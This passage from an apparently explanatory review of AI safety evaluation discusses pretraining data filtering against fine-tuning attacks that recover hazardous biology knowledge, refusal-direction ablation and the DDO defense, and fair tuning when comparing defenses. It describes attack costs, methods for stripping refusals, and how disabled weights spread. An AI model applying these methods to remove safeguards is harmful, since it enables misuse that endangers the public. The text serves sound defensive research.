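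Another approach is to keep a model from learning hazardous material during pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version, used in the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier that could let harmless ones back in.

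They then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered subjects for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two of the attacks changed all the weights and two trained an adapter. The filtered models resisted the attacks throughout, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

All four of these long attacks used the same learning rate, so they were not a wide sweep. The published curves show the average of the four, which can hide how well the most successful one did. The researchers say that they tuned their attacks to be as strong as possible and that other attacks would probably recover more.

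To compare with the 10,000 steps, they listed the longest attack in each of ten earlier papers on recovering hazardous biology knowledge. These ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. The table below shows four of those papers. Its last column multiplies the largest batch size by the largest number of steps, which gives an upper limit on the examples processed in any one run, counting repeats.

| Paper | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
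|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The new attacks ran for 20 times as many steps as the attacks on TAR in Tamirisa and colleagues' paper and processed at least 2.5 times as many examples. A step count means little without the batch size, because a large batch can make a defense seem to fail in very few steps.

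### Claimed and confirmed step counts

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside test that has confirmed resistance beyond several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues cite the same figure. This seems to contradict the result for filtering, even though Casper and O'Brien also led that work.

Both statements can be true because they cover different defenses and different testers. The figure of several hundred steps comes from attacks on safeguards that developers add after pretraining, such as unlearning and TAR, by people who did not build them. The 10,000-step figure comes from attacks on models trained with filtered pretraining data. The team that built the filter ran those attacks, and no one outside the team has confirmed the result.

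Part of the remaining gap comes from a difference in units. Casper and colleagues use *examples* to describe the resistance developers often report (thousands or tens of thousands) but *steps* to describe the result outsiders got. With a batch size of 64, 300 steps process 19,200 examples, so the two numbers are closer than they look. The developers' claims still fail, because outsiders broke RepNoise and TAR with attacks no longer than the original ones.

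Rosati and colleagues ran an outside test of the model with the strong filter, one of ten earlier safeguards they retrained at several learning rates. At the highest rate, the model passed their target of 60% on hazardous biology questions after about 126 steps. At a third of that rate, it had reached only 48% after 510 steps.

This evidence doesn't justify replacing 10,000 steps with 126. The two teams scored the questions differently, since an undefended Llama-3.1-8B gets 72% in one paper and starts at 48% in the other. The filter's developers also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full question set, so they removed questions that a model could answer from the options alone. A model can pass 60% on the full set partly by learning such tricks. Without a matching run on the unfiltered version of the same model, we can't tell how many of the 126 steps the filter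 added. The experiment does show that the learning rate matters for filtered models too, and the original attacks used only one learning rate.

### How long it takes to catch up

Glarou and Jaggi avoid some of these problems by ending the attack when the defended model matches a control. They pretrained the control on the unfiltered data, then counted how many tokens of medical research text each defended model needed to predict such text as well as the control did. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that required the fewest tokens. The table gives these counts in millions, averaged over three fine-tuning seeds.

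| Model size (weights) | Filtered documents | Filtered tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression during pretraining made the attacker do 20 times as much work as filtering alone did. Before the attack, the unlearned model looked better protected than the suppressed one because it did worse on medical questions, but it needed only a fourteenth as much fine-tuning to recover.

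The table also suggests that suppression becomes more effective in larger models, while document filtering becomes slightly less so. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a much more favorable trend for filtering individual tokens. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, had no more medical knowledge than an unfiltered model would gain with about one seven-thousandth of the pretraining compute. But that number only measures how far behind the model starts. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, a token-filtered model with a billion weights closed the gap after training on 0.23 million tokens.

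All these attacks are short in absolute terms. At the batch size and text length in *Deep Ignorance*, one step processes up to about 33,000 tokens, so the 20-fold gain would be an increase from 3 steps to 64. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the tokens used to pretrain the model. Their results come from one pretraining seed per model, with medicine as a stand-in for hazardous subjects.

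An attacked model may catch up on one measure but not on others. When the suppressed model predicted medical text as well as the control did, its answers to medical questions were still worse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar split in Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. Within 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model became much better at predicting viral sequences, but a separate measure of hazardous knowledge improved by only about 5%. A curve based on text prediction would show the defense failing much earlier than one based on the ability that worries evaluators.

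### What a delay is worth

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defense can only make the work onerous. The delays that current defenses impose do not take an onerous amount of compute to overcome. The longest attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or around $140 at a rental price of $4 an hour each. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

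Data may be a bigger obstacle. The attacks on the filtered models relied on a specialist collection of 24,453 documents, part of a wider set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to create. Someone seeking truly dangerous knowledge might struggle to assemble the equivalent. If so, the most useful measure of delay would be how much distinct, high-quality text an attacker needs, and repeated passes over the same examples would matter less. Casper and colleagues report that several studies have found that the content of the training examples strongly affects an attack. But *Deep Ignorance* notes that researchers still don't understand well how an attack's success depends on the effort put into building the dataset.

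This obstacle is much lower for behavior that takes no special knowledge. A model needs few new facts to write abuse or to stop refusing requests, and public datasets contain thousands of suitable examples. The researchers who built the filter also tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered one.

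An attacker may also be able to skip training. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. Filtering therefore delays an attacker most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

Delaying attackers is even less useful if they share their results. The first to succeed can publish the altered weights, which nobody can recall, so others don't have to repeat the work. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A defense that makes an attack 20 times as much work may deter many individuals, but it has to deter all of them to keep an unprotected copy from circulating.

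Delay is more useful against the accidental damage that Qi and colleagues distinguish from deliberate attacks, because a company that adapts a model to its own documents stops training when the model does its job. To imitate this kind of fine-tuning, the researchers who developed the filter trained their models on Wikipedia text for as long as in the hostile attacks. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, while circuit breakers on an unfiltered model quickly stopped working.

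## Comparing a new defense with fairly tuned alternatives

Papers that introduce a defense usually also claim that it leaves less harm than its rivals. That claim can be true even if the defense fails the robustness test. But a defense can also look better only because its developers tuned it more carefully.

### Image generators with equal search budgets

Some of the best evidence that tuning can explain such gains comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many variants, most with a new loss function. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of these variants on equal terms.

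Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through an image classifier, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of activations, and measures how far apart the two are. With a single activation, the formula reduces to

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. Lower is better.

The variants shared nearly the same network design, and each got the same search budget. For every variant and dataset, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random configurations from wide ranges and kept the one with the lowest FID. They then trained that configuration 50 more times with new seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these reruns for four of the variants.

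| Variant | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN (an original version) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

The ranking changes with the dataset. WGAN-GP is the best of the four on CelebA, a set of face images, and the worst on MNIST. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beats the non-saturating GAN.

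The second conclusion is a little too strong for these numbers, because WGAN's average is at least as good on all four datasets and clearly better on three. However, the 50 reruns measure only variation between seeds, and another 100 random configurations might have found a better version of either method. Someone who trained each method's best configuration only once on CIFAR-10 would also have had about a 13% chance of ranking the methods in the opposite order.

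Lucic and colleagues also estimated the best score a researcher could expect from any smaller number of trials, by repeatedly drawing that many results from the 100. They found that a "bad" variant with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. A simple example with defenses shows why. Suppose 10% of method J's configurations leave a harm score of 0.1 and the rest leave 0.7, while every configuration of method K leaves 0.4. The expected best score for J after k random trials is

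0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9ᵏ

K is ahead for budgets of up to six trials, and J is ahead for larger budgets. If the budgets were unequal, even one copy of J would appear to beat another, because J's expected score is 0.45 after five trials and 0.13 after 30.

*StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark that can reproduce 30 GANs, also identifies practices that lead to unfair comparisons. But it reports that StyleGAN2 tends to produce more varied and lower-quality images than BigGAN, another newer design. The 2017 study could not show this kind of difference because Lucic and colleagues held the network design almost constant, though they warned that larger networks might separate the methods more.

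### Early stopping and ordinary training settings

Adversarial training of image classifiers is a closer parallel. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied it in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, it fell to a low of 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end as the classifier overfitted to its training images.

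TRADES, a newer method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, measured at an early checkpoint. It looks 8 points better than plain adversarial training only when compared with the 51.4% error that plain training reaches at the end. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. With the same network and attack as in the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint of plain training had an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the recent gains over plain adversarial training.

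Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest test error uses the test data for tuning. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a smaller network. The resulting test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test data. Tuning on the test data therefore accounted for very little of the advantage of stopping early.

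Training length was only one of the neglected settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that papers on adversarial training used very different basic settings, including weight decay. This term penalizes large weights, and *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) writes it as

L = L_classify + (λ / 2) · ‖w‖²

where w stands for the network's weights. If λ is too small, the network may overfit, and if it is too large, the network fits the data poorly. Pang and colleagues report that a slightly different λ could lower accuracy under attack by more than 7%, enough to cancel the gain from a new method. They then reran earlier defenses with one set of well-chosen basic settings and got better results than anyone had published. Good settings therefore helped the newer defenses as well as the baseline.

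The best stopping point also depends on the data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) confirms that early stopping helps in ordinary adversarial training, where the best checkpoint came at about epoch 86 of 400. With 20 million extra images from a diffusion model, the best checkpoint came at the end of training, and short training left the classifier less robust. Stopping every method at epoch 86 would therefore be unfair to methods that use generated data.

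*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2026) examined how much robustness ordinary training settings can provide without a special defense. It tested two attacks that do not need access to the classifier's weights. A transfer attack builds its altered images on other models, while a query attack tries variations of an image on the target classifier and checks the outputs. For a single CIFAR-10 classifier, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48%, but lowered it from 26% to 13% under the query attack and from 95% to 83% on clean images. The best learning rate depends on the attack, so no single tuned baseline is best for both.

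They then searched 100 configurations for a compromise. The tuned baseline classifier kept 87% accuracy on clean images and scored 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Tuning removed the advantage of a defense based on JPEG compression, which scored 16 points lower than the tuned classifier under the transfer attack and the same under the query attack. Adversarial training kept most of its advantage, leading the tuned classifier by 18 points under the transfer attack and 38 under the query attack.

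### Unequal searches in papers on defenses

Rosati and colleagues describe a grid of 630 hyperparameter combinations for their defense, RepNoise, on Llama-2-7B. They tested another defense, Vaccine, at only two noise scales, ρ = 1 and ρ = 10. Under their strongest attack, the two Vaccine models had harm scores of 0.76 and 0.73, compared with 0.73 for the undefended model and 0.12 for RepNoise. In a second test, on continuing toxic text, they tested Vaccine only at ρ = 1.

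The tenfold change in ρ, Vaccine's noise scale, moved none of its six scores by more than 0.05. Vaccine may be insensitive to ρ, or a narrow range of good values may lie between the two values tested. The second possibility is plausible because RepNoise itself did far worse with a β ten times smaller or larger.

The verdict on Vaccine may still be right, since *A Few Steps Further* also found that Vaccine failed on Llama-2-7B. But the size of RepNoise's lead is unreliable, partly because Vaccine was tested with only two settings and partly because RepNoise also failed under the same attack with two other seeds.

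A developer can also tune rivals unequally without favoring the new method. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, compare eight defenses for text classifiers, including one of their own. Three of the defenses disturb the numerical encoding of the words during training, and for these they used a software library's default settings. For two forms of label smoothing, which trains the classifier to be less certain of its answers, they tried five strengths. The last two adjust a "temperature" that controls the classifier's confidence in training. One of these is their own method, which sets

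T = T_base + α · H(p)

where H(p) measures how uncertain the prediction is. They used fixed values for both temperature methods, with a temperature of 10 and α = 0.5.

The temperature methods did best. Their lead over label smoothing can't be due to a larger search in this benchmark, because label smoothing had five settings to choose from and the temperature methods had one. Their lead over the three defenses run with library defaults is less certain. On a set of movie reviews, one of those defenses raised the BERT model's accuracy under attack only from 6.6% to 8.7%. That defense may be weak, or its default limit on the perturbation may be wrong for this model.

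Wang and Lin tried three learning rates, but picked the one with the best accuracy on unattacked text. Zimmer and Karame's results show that a learning rate that is good for accuracy on unattacked text can be poor for robustness.

### Decoy Direction Optimization and its rivals

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) made a more serious attempt at a fair comparison. Their defense, DDO, addresses an attack that removes a chat model's refusals without any training. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one direction in the activations. The attacker estimates this direction by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, then removes it. DDO changes a few neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a strong signal in an unrelated decoy direction. This skews the attacker's estimate toward the decoy, so removing the estimated direction leaves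 most of the refusal mechanism in place.

The DDO paper compares DDO on five models with four trained defenses: Circuit Breakers, RepBend, latent adversarial training (LAT) and ReFAT, which trains the model to refuse even without the refusal direction. The researchers tried three configurations for each defense and model. If attack success stayed above 50%, they retrained the best configuration for twice as many steps. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to propose another configuration based on the defense's original paper, the search ranges and the earlier results. They reported the best version of each competing defense.

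The rival methods were tuned over much more than two noise settings, but DDO got 30 trials per model, 15 for each of two versions. DDO's trials covered six hyperparameters. The rivals' trials changed only one or two main settings, and when they changed two, they usually raised both together. LAT's three configurations raised the noise limit along with the number of adversary moves, so the search would have missed any good combination of high noise and few moves.

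Claude's proposals never beat the best earlier configuration. This is only weak evidence that the rivals had little room to improve, because each pair got just one extra trial. In six of the 20 pairs, the reported attack success rate was already 0.0%, so no proposal could have lowered it.

The selection rule is a bigger problem than the number of trials. Muhamed and colleagues picked each rival's configuration by lowest attack success alone. For DDO, they also required, where feasible, that the share of harmless prompts the model answered fall by less than 20 percentage points. A rule without such a limit favors a model that refuses everything. LAT on the Yi model had an attack success rate of 0.0%, but it fully answered only 0.4% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and scored 1 out of 10 for conversation. The rule would have rejected another LAT configuration that kept the model useful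 but let 5% of attacks succeed.

The table applies a similar limit to the reported versions. It shows attack success for the best rival defense whose score on the harmless prompts fell by less than 20 points.

| Model | Undefended | DDO | Best rival within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 0.0% (three rivals) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% (ReFAT) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 5.5% (RepBend) |
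| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 35.2% (Circuit Breakers) |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 6.5% (Circuit Breakers) |

DDO leads on four of the five models, but by a wide margin only on Mistral. On Yi, two of the three rivals at 0.0% answered direct harmful requests more often than the undefended model did. The third, ReFAT, answered almost none, but its conversation score was 6.6, compared with 7.8 for DDO. The rivals might have done even better if their searches had used the limit from the start.

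The main comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used six trained defenses as released by other researchers, which avoids the risk of a badly built copy. Attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against DDO, 1.1% against Circuit Breakers, and between 4.4% and 18.1% against the other five defenses. But Muhamed and colleagues tuned DDO against the kind of attack in the test, while the other defenses' developers had chosen settings with a range of attacks in mind. Muhamed and colleagues also trained their own copies of the other defenses on Llama-3. Comparing these with the released versions would be a good check on the copies they made for the other five models.

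DDO's advantage was smaller against attacks that adapt to the defense. When the attacker estimated and removed a new direction up to eight times, the worst result was 58% for RepBend, 60% for ReFAT, 65% for a version of DDO with several decoys, and 75% for Circuit Breakers. A separately tuned version of the same DDO design also reached 75%, but only the 65% appears in the abstract. The tuned model reached 75% after the attack had badly damaged it. One round earlier, when it could still hold a reasonable conversation, the figure was 66%, so the difference is less serious than it looks.

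### Comparisons that hide a real benefit

A comparison can also underrate a new method, most commonly by running it at its default settings on a model its developers never used. One version of DDO overwrites the chosen neurons, and the other adds to them. Overwriting worked better on Llama-3, but a tester who therefore used it on Mistral would have measured an attack success rate of 42%, compared with 0% for adding. On GLM-4, overwriting was again better, with a rate of 2% compared with 48% for adding.

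Treating all methods identically can have the same effect. Rice and colleagues tested adversarial training with extra images labeled by another classifier. At the end of training, the robust error averaged 47.1%, no better than the 46.9% from early stopping without the extra images. But the error varied widely from one epoch to the next, and the best checkpoint reached 40.2%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so random variation in which images were chosen would change a score by only about half a point. Most of the gain at the best checkpoint is therefore real, but a comparison at the final epoch would have missed it.

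The third way is to tune the rival on the final test. Suppose a tester tries five equally good configurations of the rival, and random variation gives each harm score a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too low on average. If the tester tuned the new method on separate prompts, its score doesn't get the same reduction, and a true advantage of 3 points disappears. The same selection effect can make a new defense look better than it is after 30 trials.

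Testing on new prompts corrects for this luck, but not for a rival defense that works against only one attack. Booster looked excellent against the attack used to tune it and failed against a stronger one. A rival tuned against a single attack could match a new method in the test and do much worse against a different attack. Testers can avoid this by tuning every method on one set of attacks and comparing the methods on another.

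### How large a difference has to be

Small test sets limit what even a fair comparison can show. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts, and seldom explain how they chose it. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

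The difference between two defenses' scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If each defense is tested on its own random sample of n prompts and both scores are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 / n). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference larger than about twice this value.

| Prompts per defense | Approximate difference needed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 22 points |
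| 100 | 14 points |
| 150 | 12 points |
| 500 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

Testing both defenses on the same prompts can help distinguish smaller differences from chance. Suppose attacks succeed on 75 of 150 prompts against the rival and on 63 against the new defense, a gap of 8 points. If the new defense blocks 12 of the 75 attacks that beat the rival and lets no others through, the standard error is 2.2 points and the gap is convincing. If it blocks 42 of them but lets through 30 that the rival blocked, the standard error is 5.6 points and the gap could easily be chance. Both cases produce the same success rates, so a paper needs to publish results for each prompt for readers to tell them apart.

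The threshold is also lower when success rates are close to zero. DDO's 5.5-point lead on Gemma-2 is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, but its 0.4-point lead on Qwen3 could easily be due to chance. Neither comparison accounts for random variation in training, which could only be measured by training each defended model several times.

Differences in setup can matter as much as the number of prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of prompt template, numerical precision and rules for the attack text. Its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%. If a new defense beats a figure copied from another paper by 10 points, the entire lead may therefore come from differences in setup. Muhamed and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every defense with the same attacks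 and judges.

### Equal trials, equal compute or equal ability loss

Researchers can agree that a comparison should be fair but disagree about what to equalize, and the choice matters a lot when comparing DDO with its rivals. The table's totals exclude the scoring of each trial and any runs beyond each rival's first three.

| Defense | Time per configuration | Configurations per model | Total training time | Trials possible in 15 hours |
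|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 1 hour | 3 to 5 | At least 3 hours | 15 |
| RepBend | 5 hours | 3 to 5 | At least 15 hours | 3 |
| ReFAT | 8 hours | 3 to 5 | At least 24 hours | 1 |
| LAT | 15 hours | 3 to 5 | At least 45 hours | 1 |
| DDO | 2 minutes | 30 | 1 hour | 450 |

DDO had at least six times as many trials as any rival, but every rival had at least three times as much compute as DDO. Muhamed and colleagues claim that DDO uses 30 to 450 times less compute per configuration. Counting both searches, with three trials for each rival, reduces that advantage to 3 to 45 times. Training Circuit Breakers once at known settings takes about as much compute as the whole DDO search.

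Trials are easy to count, but giving every method the same number favors methods with few hyperparameters, because a fixed number of trials covers a small search space better. Lucic and colleagues accepted this bias, reasoning that anyone who uses a complicated method has to search its large space too. They also noted that popular methods may start with an advantage, since many people have already looked for good settings for them.

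Giving each defense equal compute suits a developer with a fixed compute budget who wants to know which one to use, but it is a poor way to find out how well a compute-intensive method can perform. In 15 hours, LAT would get only one trial, and if it failed, the reason might only be that the first hyperparameters were poorly chosen. Plotting the best score against the number of trials, as Lucic and colleagues did, avoids having to pick one budget. Readers can convert trials to hours and see whether a method was still improving when the search stopped.

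Under either rule, a method can still win by damaging the model. To prevent this, the tester has to limit how much ability the model can lose and choose the safest version of each defense within that limit. Zimmer and Karame did something similar when they accepted only configurations that lost at most 5 points of accuracy on clean images. The limit must cover the abilities that a defense is likely to damage. As with TAR, a limit based on MMLU alone would not be enough, because LAT left Yi's MMLU score unchanged at 71.3%.

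Counting trials leaves out the work of designing the new method. Muhamed and colleagues tried 14 other mechanisms before or alongside DDO and published the failures. DDO had an advantage because it was selected from many ideas tested on some of the same models, while the rival defenses' designs were already fixed. Testing on unfamiliar models reduces this advantage. DDO kept attack success below 10% on seven more models, but the researchers retuned it for each one and did not test the rival defenses on them.
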